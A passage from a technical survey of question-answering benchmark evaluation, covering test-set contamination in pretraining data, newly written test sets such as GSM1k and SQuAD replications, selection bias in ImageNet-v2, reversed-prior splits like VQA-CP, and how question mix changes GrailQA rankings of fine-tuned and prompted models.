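The scores of T5-11B, DPR and BART are now mainly of historical interest. Current language models are trained on a large part of the web, which may include test questions that are absent from the benchmark's own training set. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) lists Natural Questions and TriviaQA among the datasets with reported contamination in GPT-3. Sorting questions for such a model requires searching its pretraining data, which is usually possible only if the developers have released it.

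*Gaperon* (2025) describes a search of this kind for MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. An estimated 24% of the questions appeared word for word in the training data of OLMo-2, an open language model, compared with 1% for its predecessor, OLMo-1. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the others, with a gap of 11.0 points in the humanities and only 0.3 in the social sciences. Even if memorization explained the whole 6.2-point gap, it would add only about 1.5 points to the overall score, because it would affect only 24% of the questions.

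Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer, had an even larger gap of 14.2 points on the same humanities questions. It may have trained on many of the same web pages, so a model trained on OLMo-1's data would be a better control for OLMo-2. The researchers caution that the questions they found may be easier, or that the models may have seen them in other helpful contexts. OLMo-2's data is not unusual, since *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of MMLU questions overlap heavily with another large web corpus.

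Other recent studies found small effects. *HRM-Text* (2026) looked for short sequences of words that DROP questions share with its model's pretraining data. The model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap, compared with an average of 82.3 on random samples of the same size. The difference is 2.5 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be because the overlapping questions are easier.

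*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) applies a similar test to models that answer spoken questions. The researchers removed the overlapping questions and compared the resulting scores with those from 100 random removals of the same number of questions. Only 0.4% of spoken WebQuestions and 2.5% of spoken TriviaQA questions overlapped, and removing them made no clear difference. On a third benchmark, with 7.7% overlap, removing them lowered some models' scores by 1.4 to 2.1 points, but few of these effects were statistically significant. That test set had only 277 questions left, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

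In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) sorted questions by the number of pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000. To test whether questions with fewer documents were simply harder, they looked at human accuracy on Natural Questions, and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But the annotators could see a relevant text, so their scores don't measure how hard the facts are to remember.

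Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model twice, once with all the documents and once without those relevant to a sample of questions. Without them, the model did much worse on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents caused the higher scores. But a document about Dante's birth in Florence is not a leaked test question, and learning facts from such documents is what a closed-book test is supposed to measure.

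Searches for matching text also miss paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. In Olmo 3's training data, they found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate, so difficulty and overlap are linked here too.

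A more serious problem with sorting is that it can miss gains that extend to questions without overlap. For their training experiments, they took 250 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of them. Its accuracy was 66.0% before this training. Afterwards it was 85.8% on that half and 86.2% on the other half. Comparing the two halves would suggest that overlap had no effect, although both scores had risen by about 20 points.

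Some of that rise may be legitimate learning, because the training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model. Accuracy on a related detective-story benchmark didn't improve, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it, so this is weak evidence that the skill was specific to MuSR. The effect was different on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where training on exact copies of half the tasks raised accuracy on that half from 46.4% to 63.0%, and on the other half only to 48.8%. Sorting questions by overlap can therefore detect memory of individual questions, but it can miss what a model learns about a benchmark as a whole.

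## New test questions, and questions chosen to be hard

Re-splits and overlap groups reuse a benchmark's old questions. Researchers can also write new questions using the original procedure and run existing systems on them without retraining. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, a lower score means the old score was inflated. But making two sets equally hard is difficult, and some benchmark builders choose harder questions on purpose.

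### New test sets for SQuAD

By 2020, developers had been competing on SQuAD for almost four years. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a stretch of text in that passage. The test set is secret, so developers couldn't train on it, but they could use earlier test results to decide what to try next. A system developed this way may become fitted to the quirks of one set of questions, which is called adaptive overfitting.

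In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, under nearly the same conditions as the original test set. One set used other Wikipedia articles from the original list, as they stood in 2016. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The researchers then ran over 100 leaderboard models exactly as submitted. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training questions.

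| New test set | Average fall in F1, models | Fall in F1, people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues found that models' scores on the new Wikipedia questions rise in an almost perfectly straight line with their scores on the old test. Adaptive overfitting should hurt the later, higher-scoring models most, which would make the line level off at the top. The line's slope is slightly below 1, meaning that one extra point on the old test goes with slightly less than one extra point on the new one. The top model, XLNet, did lose more (2.7 points) than AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, an older and weaker system (0.7). But the human scores suggest a reason other than overfitting. People and XLNet both scored 95.1 on the old questions, and on the new ones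 people scored 92.4 and XLNet 92.3. Since the people had not tuned their answers to the old test, the new questions were probably a little harder for anyone near the top.

The method can detect models that trained on the questions used to score them. When Miller and colleagues compared scores on SQuAD's public development set with scores on its secret test set, the three models that stood out from the rest had all trained on the development set.

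On the Reddit and Amazon questions, the models' scores fell much more than human scores did, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. The models had trained on Wikipedia and didn't transfer well to other kinds of text. Stronger models lost fewer points. On Amazon, XLNet-123 lost 9.2 points and BiDAF lost 21.0, so the gap between them widened from 17.7 points to 29.5.

The ranking mostly held. On the new Wikipedia questions, XLNet stayed first and XLNet-123 went from second to fourth, although less than half a point separated the top four. On the Amazon questions, XLNet fell from first to fifth. It also lost nearly 10 points of F1 on the New York Times questions, where a typical BERT model lost about 2. Cleaning up unusual characters in the text did not help.

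Miller and colleagues also checked whether a change in the mix of questions explained the falls in scores. They sorted questions by answer type, by the grammatical difference between question and passage, and by the reasoning required, and then re-weighted each model's old scores to match the new mix. None of these three factors explained more than a small part of the falls.

### GSM1k

GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. People wrote all of them without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

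| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change | Change with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 | −0.1 |

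The falls were mostly in certain model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models. The leading models of the time showed almost none. The standard error of each change is roughly 1 to 2 points, so a pattern across a family is more informative than a single model's result. The change also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k with the standard prompt, but 6 points lower with the other. Switching from the standard prompt also raised its GSM8k score from 19% to 76%, probably because the scoring program had been rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format.

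Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether GSM1k is harder than GSM8k. Annotators who saw one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8k picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8k, but fourteen people are too few to detect a small difference. The researchers also tested two models whose training data is older than GSM8k, which makes them strict controls. But one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its score could hardly have dropped.

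Comparing models with similar GSM8k scores is more convincing. Llama 2 70B solved 55.2% of GSM8k and 54.4% of GSM1k, while Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%. If the GSM1k problems were harder, both models should have lost several points.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8k test set. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what precedes it. They added up the logarithms of these probabilities over a problem and divided by its number of characters, c, so that models that break text into different pieces can be compared:

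```
(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)
```

A high value suggests that the model has seen the text before. Models with higher values tended to lose more points on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which would make the square only 0.13.)

Memorised problems therefore explain only part of the falls. Math-Shepherd lost 7 points although it was not especially likely to generate the test set. Its developers had used a second model to reward correct steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this gave the model information about GSM8k solutions. The Llemma models had a high probability of generating the test set, but their scores barely fell. Their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, which evidently did little to raise their scores.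 A model can also lose points on new problems because its developers trained it on material similar to GSM8k or chose the version that did best on GSM8k.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

New questions can reveal that a model remembers particular old ones, but they may not reveal heavy practice on a type of question. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this practice "biased overtraining" and distinguishes it from contamination with test questions. A model drilled on thousands of school word problems might score equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k even if it were much worse at other mathematics. The MuSR experiment has the same implication, since training on half of the benchmark raised scores equally on both halves.

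Researchers can measure score inflation directly by training a model on the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. Another version, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of each benchmark, averaged 53.3%. That difference of about 11 points is somewhat larger than the largest fall on GSM1k. However, a third version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 61.2%, so a big gain on a benchmark can come from ordinary training, and training on the answers doesn't guarantee a high score.

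Leaks also occur before developers tune a model for particular tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers 20 benchmarks, reports that some publicly available base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction is severe, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. If a model can recite a fifth of a benchmark, its corrected score can't exceed 80%.

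Questions from a new test set can later turn up in web text. *Infini-gram mini* found 32.6% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, in a web corpus collected up to 2022, about 17 times the share in a corpus from 2020. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, so a newer model's score on it can't be read the same way, because the model may have trained on the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends keeping some questions back for this reason. It also warns that heavy use of a benchmark can cause overfitting even when developers act in good faith, because they keep the methods that suit it. The SQuAD results show that heavy use doesn't always cause overfitting, at least when the test questions are secret.

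### A harder test set by accident

A new test set can be harder than the old one even when its builders take care to match it. In image recognition, for example, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2 in 2019 as a new test set for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of this drop to how the images were chosen (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020).

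Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by how clear the images were. They showed each image and its proposed label to about ten annotators and recorded the selection frequency, which is the share who accepted the label. They then chose new images from the photo site Flickr with the same selection frequencies as the old ones. But ten votes give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is.

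Suppose every image in an old test set is so clear that all annotators accept its label. The candidates for the new set are 200 equally clear images and 800 doubtful ones, and each annotator accepts a doubtful image's label with a probability of one half. The builders show every candidate to three annotators and keep those that all three accept, so the new images have the same unanimous votes as the old ones. A model is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of doubtful ones.

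```
clear images kept       200 × 1³     = 200
doubtful images kept    800 × (1/2)³ = 100

accuracy, old set       90%
accuracy, new set       (200 × 90 + 100 × 60) / 300 = 80%
```

The model loses 10 points because a third of the new images are doubtful ones that happened to get three votes. The votes are unbiased for each image, but there are so many doubtful candidates that those accepted by chance make up a large share of the images kept. Every image in both sets got all three votes, so the votes already collected can't reveal the problem. Three new annotators would accept the old images 100% of the time and the new ones only about 83% of the time.

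Engstrom and colleagues did the equivalent, showing the images to 40 new annotators. In the original votes, the new images had looked slightly clearer than the old ones, with average selection frequencies of 73% and 71%. With new votes, the order reversed, at 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old. (Both figures rose, probably because the researchers hired more reliable annotators.)

More votes per image reduce the bias but don't remove it. Write n for the number of votes. In the paper's simplified model, the selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β, and the old test set follows a similar curve shifted upwards. The new set is then a blend of the two, and the share that looks like the unfiltered pool is

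```
(α + β) / (n + α + β)
```

With α = β = 2, this share is 44% with 5 votes, 29% with 10 and 9% with 40. The original data fit this pattern, since the models' scores fell by 14 points when the new set was built with 5 votes per image, and by 12 points with 10.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had been as clear as the old ones. Re-weighting the results with the 40 new votes reduced the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two corrections for the noise remaining in those votes reduced it further, to 4.6 and 3.6. By the last estimate, image selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, give or take 1.5. The remainder could include real weakness on new images or further selection bias, for example because the old images had passed two rounds of checking by different annotators and the new ones only one.

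The same thing can happen with questions whenever builders match sets by a noisy measure of difficulty and the pool they draw from differs from the old test set. It can also make a new set easier. For GSM1k, annotators wrote 2,108 problems, and Zhang and colleagues discarded 689 because a second person got a different answer. That removed faulty problems, but probably also some hard ones.

### GrailQA++

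Half of GrailQA's test questions are zero-shot, but most of these have very short queries. *GrailQA++* (Dutt, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) describes a query's structure by its shape, which is the graph connecting its named entities to the answer, with all names removed. The paper calls a shape simple if it has fewer than three relations. In GrailQA's development set, 97% of the zero-shot questions have one of three simple shapes, and 78% need only one step from a named entity to the answer.

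GrailQA++, a new test set, has 3,861 zero-shot questions, half of them simple. Experts wrote 695, and the rest come from three older Freebase benchmarks. The researchers tested two systems trained on GrailQA and gave both the correct entities. RNG-KBQA lists candidate queries, ranks them and uses a language model to produce the final one, while ArcaneQA builds a query piece by piece.

| Questions | Simple shapes (%) | RNG-KBQA, F1 | ArcaneQA, F1 |
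|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA, zero-shot development | 97 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| GrailQA++, all | 50 | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| – written by experts | 47 | 70.2 | 49.9 |
| – from GraphQuestions | 85 | 61.7 | 44.8 |
| – from WebQuestionsSP | 75 | 25.9 | 28.7 |
| – from ComplexWebQuestions | 32 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

Both systems lost almost 50 points. Dutt and colleagues attribute this partly to GrailQA's skew towards simple shapes but don't estimate how much. Their scores for each shape allow an estimate for the six shapes that occur in both sets, which cover 88% of GrailQA++:

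| Average F1 on the six shared shapes | RNG-KBQA | ArcaneQA |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores, old mix | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Old scores, new mix | 63.7 | 50.7 |
| New scores, old mix | 57.5 | 46.2 |
| New scores, new mix | 41.9 | 34.9 |

For RNG-KBQA, the mix effect is 22 points with the old scores and 16 with the new ones, or between a third and a half of the 44-point fall. For ArcaneQA, it is between 11 and 31 points of a 47-point fall. The higher figures are unreliable because GrailQA has very few complex questions. One question shape has only 18 examples there but makes up almost a quarter of the shared questions in GrailQA++.

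The rest of the fall occurred on questions with the same shape, and its main cause seems to be the source of the questions. RNG-KBQA scored only 25.9 on the WebQuestionsSP questions, although three quarters of them are simple, and 70.2 on the experts' questions, more than half of which are complex. Even among questions that need a single step, it scored 91.2 on the experts' questions and 36.7 on those from WebQuestionsSP.

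The wording may explain much of this difference. WebQuestionsSP questions came from web searchers and average fewer than 7 words. The experts agreed to mention every intermediate step, and their questions average 17 words. The older benchmarks also have their own conventions, which neither system had learned. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole fall to a failure at complex reasoning. With the experts' wording, RNG-KBQA scored 88.8 on one complex shape, twice its GrailQA score for that shape.

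Dutt and colleagues also used a stricter definition of zero-shot, excluding any question with a relation whose inverse appears in GrailQA's training set. Many Freebase relations have an inverse, such as "written by" for "author of", and seeing one in training could help a model with the other.

RNG-KBQA led on both sets, but the systems have different weaknesses. RNG-KBQA lists candidates for only five query shapes, so it can almost never write a query of any other shape. On questions that follow a chain of three relations, ArcaneQA scored 22.1 and RNG-KBQA 10.1. ArcaneQA would rank first on a test with enough of these questions.

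### Reversing the usual answers

Some benchmark builders design a split to defeat a particular shortcut. In visual question answering, a system gets a photograph and a question about it. Many answers are predictable from the question, so a system can do well by answering "tennis" to questions that begin "What sport" and hardly looking at the picture. To penalise this, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues re-split two versions of the VQA dataset in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017). They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test set. If "What color is the …?" questions with the answer "white" go into training, the test questions with that opening have other colours as answers. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

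The scores below are for the second version, with retrained systems. NMN, SAN and MCB are neural networks that use both the picture and the question.

| System | All questions, VQA | All questions, VQA-CP | Yes/no, VQA | Yes/no, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 32.1 | 8.8 | 64.4 | 19.4 |
| Neural network without the picture | 43.0 | 16.0 | 68.0 | 35.1 |
| NMN | 51.6 | 27.5 | 73.4 | 38.9 |
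| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 68.9 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 | 41.0 |

SAN was slightly ahead of NMN on the original split and 2.5 points behind on the new one. Their ranking reversed in the same way on the first version of the dataset.

On yes/no questions, every system did worse than a coin toss, which would score about 50%. The habit lowers scores on the new split, so they fall by more than it had inflated them on the old one. The clearest example is the network without the picture, whose knowledge of common answers put it 18 points above a coin toss on the old split and 15 points below on the new one. That is a fall of 33 points, almost twice the original advantage.

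Agrawal and colleagues built a system, GVQA, that separates recognising things in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.3 on VQA-CP, 6.3 points above SAN, but trailed SAN by 3.8 points on the original split. Nearly all of its advantage on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions. They repeated the comparison on four random versions of the VQA-CP split, and GVQA scored higher than SAN each time, by an average of 7.1 points. This showed that the result did not depend on one particular split, which was not checked for the 2022 re-splits of the knowledge-graph benchmarks.

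### How to score well on a reversed split

A developer who knows how VQA-CP was made can exploit it. Suppose 80% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes" and 20% are "no". Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, so a system can invert the training frequencies and answer "no" 80% of the time. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, tried this without using the pictures. They also trained a standard model and made it give its second choice every time. To see how much accuracy these tricks lose when answers follow the training pattern, they tested every method on 8,000 questions held out from the training data.

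| Method | Yes/no, held-out training | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers at training frequencies | 70.1 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random answers at inverse frequencies | 55.4 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Standard model | 79.5 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Standard model, second choice | 44.1 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |

Random guessing, with answers chosen in inverse proportion to their frequency, beat every published method in the paper's comparison on yes/no and number questions. The best published scores on those questions had been 72.8 and 31.1, respectively. Random guessing scored 31.8 overall, slightly above GVQA.

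Many published methods benefited from the reversal, some deliberately and others without their developers realising it. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most developers chose settings by their test scores, which favours settings that happen to invert the training answers. Developers checked that their methods still worked on ordinary questions only after retraining them on the original VQA, where the answers are more balanced and the inversion does little damage.

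Teney and colleagues showed how misleading this check can be with their own method, which discourages a model from giving the correct answer when the question comes with a random picture. It scored 55.4 on VQA-CP, above the best published result of 52.0. After retraining on the original VQA, it was less than 3 points behind the standard model, but the version trained on VQA-CP was more than 10 points behind on the held-out questions. They recommend always testing the same trained model on both kinds of question, and suggest concentrating on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, because random guessing almost never gets these right.

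A query split has a similar weakness. No test question has a query pattern from training, so a developer could make a system discard every pattern it has seen without losing any correct answers. In the 2018 text-to-SQL experiments, this would have ruled out most of the copying model's wrong queries on Advising. The score might rise, but the system would fail on any question that needs a query pattern from training.

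### Questions kept because a system failed them

Benchmark builders can also make a test harder by running an existing system on candidate questions and keeping only those it gets wrong. That system's score on the resulting test can't be compared with other systems' scores.

Suppose systems A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and both get the same 250 wrong. The benchmark's builders keep only the 400 questions that A got wrong. A scores 0% on them, while B answers 150 correctly and scores 37.5%. If the builders had used B to choose the questions, the scores would be reversed. The two systems are equally accurate on the original candidates, so their ranking depends only on which one the builders used to choose the questions.

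Other systems may also be at a disadvantage if they resemble A, the system used to select the questions. A newer version of A, or a system trained on A's output, will probably share many of its mistakes, so unrelated systems that share fewer will look better by comparison. The ranking is most trustworthy among systems that have about equally little in common with A.

A's score can also rise without any improvement. Many systems give different answers on different runs, so some of the failures were bad luck. Suppose A always gets half of the candidates right and has a one-in-five chance on each of the others. It averages 60%, and the builders keep the 400 or so questions it fails. If they run A again on these, it will get about 20% right. The builders have chosen questions by a noisy measurement, which is also how doubtful images got into ImageNet-v2. A fair estimate of A's score on the kept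 questions needs a new run, and even that score is unsuitable for comparing A with B.

Keeping only the questions that A fails also raises the share of faulty questions. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong reference answer, A will usually be marked wrong on them, so they will stay in the test. Their share can then rise from 5% of the candidates to 12.5% of the test. No system could score much above 87.5% by answering correctly, and some of the apparent difficulty would be annotation error. Builders can reduce this problem by having people recheck the questions that A failed, and by publishing every system's score on a random sample of the original candidates.

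## What published results show now that language models are on the leaderboards

Most papers that introduce a question-answering system compare it with scores copied from earlier papers, without a control system or a second split. If the results table reports scores by level, readers can still work out how a different question mix would change the ranking. *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores for GrailQA. Its table includes systems fine-tuned on GrailQA's training questions and prompted models, which are language models that work from instructions alone, without that training. The fine-tuned systems do best on i.i.d. questions, while the prompted models do best on zero-shot questions.

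### GrailQA scores by level

The table gives exact match on the development set:

| System | Fine-tuned on GrailQA | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | no | 46.0 | 51.4 | 68.7 | 60.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | no | 64.0 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | no | 55.6 | 56.2 | 77.4 | 68.6 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | no | 62.0 | 62.9 | 79.1 | 72.0 |
| TIARA (2022) | yes | 88.4 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
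| KBQA-R1 (2025) | yes | 90.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| GAPD (2026) | yes | 92.8 | 82.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

TIARA retrieves entities, relations and example queries that seem relevant to a question, and a fine-tuned T5 model then writes the logical form. The other systems build the query step by step. The model chooses an action, such as following a relation, combining two partial queries or counting, and a program runs it on Freebase and returns the result. KBQA-R1 and GAPD do this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, trained on GrailQA. The four prompted models use the same interface without that training. Stronger models have come out since, so the prompted models' scores are not an upper limit for prompting.

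To save money, the researchers tested the prompted models on only 200 GrailQA questions. Claude's percentages are consistent with a sample of 50 i.i.d., 35 compositional and 115 zero-shot questions, which gives standard errors of about 7, 8 and 4 points. The 17-point gap between its i.i.d. and zero-shot scores is a little over two standard errors. The other three models show the same pattern, but they aren't independent confirmation, because an unrepresentative sample would affect all four.

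Results on other samples show a similar pattern. *KGFR* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 GrailQA questions to test a system that combines a graph retriever with an off-the-shelf language model. The system scored 79.4 on i.i.d., 74.8 on compositional and 82.4 on zero-shot questions. Two earlier agents in the paper's table, ToG and PoG, also did best on zero-shot questions and worst on compositional ones. But the gaps between i.i.d. and zero-shot scores are only 2.6 to 5.4 points, so chance may have widened Claude's gap.

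### What the levels mean for a model that skipped the training set

A question's level depends on GrailQA's training set, which Claude did not train on. GrailQA therefore gave Claude no more preparation for i.i.d. questions than for zero-shot ones. There is no reason to expect a prompted model's scores to fall from the i.i.d. level to the zero-shot level.

The same problem affects systems trained on other datasets. Cui and colleagues trained their retriever on ComplexWebQuestions, which also uses Freebase, so its training data may include relations that GrailQA's builders kept out of their training set.

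The interface also makes unseen relations less of an obstacle. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is which time zones end daylight saving on the same day as the Atlantic time zone. The model used the wrong name for a relation, and the interface replaced it with the most similar relation attached to the entity. *KBQA-R1* reports that removing this matching step lowered the trained system's F1 on GrailQA from 86.1 to 67.1. Freebase's relation names are also fairly readable, so a model can often identify the right one when shown it.

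If GrailQA training mainly helps with i.i.d. questions, systems with more of it should do relatively better on them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowCoder-A1*, provide an intermediate case. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 563 successful solutions to GrailQA questions, then improved it by reinforcement learning on another 3,000 examples. That is about a twelfth of the usual amount. The table compares F1 scores:

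| System | GrailQA training examples | i.i.d. | Zero-shot | i.i.d. minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0 | 68.6 | 81.9 | −13.3 |
| KnowCoder-A1, first stage | 563 | 60.6 | 67.2 | −6.6 |
| KnowCoder-A1, final | 3,563 | 81.1 | 84.1 | −3.0 |
| GAPD | about 44,000 | 93.8 | 88.7 | +5.1 |
| KBQA-R1 | about 44,000 | 91.5 | 85.2 | +6.3 |
| TIARA | about 44,000 | 91.2 | 80.7 | +10.5 |

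The last column rises with the amount of training, as expected. The order of neighbouring rows could easily change, since Chen and colleagues tested on 600 questions and the systems differ in many other ways. The contrast between Claude and the fully trained systems is more reliable. Chen and colleagues also suggest that large training sets help on the i.i.d. and compositional levels because they cover more of the specific patterns.

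### Learned habits, simpler questions or exposure in pretraining

Trained systems learn a benchmark's conventions, as Walter and Bast found for LC-QuAD 2.0. In WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), Chen and colleagues found that a present-tense question may refer to 2015, when the database stopped changing. Their model often missed this unstated condition. A prompted model has to guess such conventions.

Claude and KBQA-R1 use the same interface, so comparing them is the best way to measure the effect of training. KBQA-R1 leads by 22.9 F1 points on i.i.d. questions, 13.7 on compositional questions and 3.3 on zero-shot questions. Claude is a much more capable model generally, which should help it at every level. The shrinking lead therefore suggests that much of what KBQA-R1 learned from GrailQA applies to familiar relations and patterns. A convention that applied equally to all questions would have helped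 on zero-shot questions too.

Dutt and colleagues found that most of the zero-shot development questions need only one step, which probably also explains some of the pattern. An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They changed the training reward so that a model got full credit for including one correct answer, and it learned to return too many. F1 fell by 35.6 points on i.i.d. questions, 20.0 on compositional questions and 10.5 on zero-shot questions. Returning too many answers should lower F1 less when a question has few conditions to ignore.

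Similar evidence comes from ChatGPT answering without access to the graph. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) lists its F1 as 19.6 on GrailQA's i.i.d. questions and 25.3 overall. Neither the interface nor the training set can explain that difference, so the i.i.d. questions seem to be harder in themselves, at least for a model answering from memory.

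Their own system is an exception to the pattern, because it does not do worse on i.i.d. questions even though no part of it is fine-tuned. It ranks possible paths through the graph with a fixed formula and uses an off-the-shelf language model to choose among the best ones. Its F1 is 92.4 on i.i.d. questions and 86.7 overall. One optional term in the formula uses how often each type of path appears in the training questions, so the system may still draw on the training set.

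Language models may also have seen GrailQA during pretraining, since its training and development questions are public. This could raise their scores, but it is unlikely to make them highest at the zero-shot level. Memorised training questions should help most with i.i.d. questions, which repeat their patterns, while memorised development questions should help at all three levels.

One way to look for memorised answers is to ask the questions without giving access to the graph. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpCredit*, did this with three small open models:

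| Model, without the graph | GrailQA, Hits@1 | ComplexWebQuestions, Hits@1 | WebQSP, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8 | 22.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 25.7 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 28.1 | 55.5 |

KBQA-R1 and GAPD build on Llama 3.1 8B, which can answer only about a fifth of GrailQA's questions from memory, so memorised answers can explain little of the two systems' GrailQA scores of 84 to 88. The WebQSP scores are harder to interpret, because its questions often concern famous people and places, and a model could know the answers without having seen the benchmark. Llama's result is also weak evidence about Claude or other large models, which remember far more.

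### When the question mix picks the winner

TIARA leads Claude by 26.4 points of exact match on i.i.d. questions and 3.5 on compositional questions, but trails by 5.8 on zero-shot questions. The next table uses these GrailQA scores to calculate scores for other question mixes. None of the three systems was tested on LC-QuAD 2.0 or QALD-9*.

| Question mix | i.i.d. / compositional / zero-shot (%) | TIARA | Claude | GAPD |
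|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0, original | 76.5 / 15.7 / 7.8 | 83.8 | 63.5 | 90.8 |
| GrailQA test set | 25 / 25 / 50 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 87.7 |
| QALD-9* | 8.1 / 23.7 / 68.2 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

Between the first mix and the last, TIARA's score falls by 11 points and Claude's rises by 10, so TIARA goes from leading by 20 points to trailing by 1. The last mix is harder than the first for TIARA but easier for Claude.

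However, the reversal needs an unusual question mix. Claude can lead only if fewer than 18% of the questions are i.i.d., even when all the others are zero-shot. With the other four mixes from the 2022 re-splitting study, TIARA would lead by 7 to 13 points. Claude's 1-point lead is also very uncertain because its sample is small, with a 95% interval from roughly 5.5 points behind to 7.5 points ahead. TIARA's 20-point lead is well outside sampling error.

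The exact-match scores also may not be comparable. Sun and colleagues compare answer sets, but TIARA's score comes from an earlier paper and probably uses GrailQA's original definition, which compares logical forms. If so, Claude gets credit for a query that returns the right answers but differs from the reference logical form, while TIARA does not.

F1 avoids this problem because it compares answers for both systems. By F1, Claude leads by only 1.2 points on zero-shot questions, and TIARA leads by 2.4 points even with the QALD-9* mix. Claude would come first only if more than 83% of the questions were zero-shot. The reversal therefore depends on the metric as well as the mix.

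### The best fine-tuned systems

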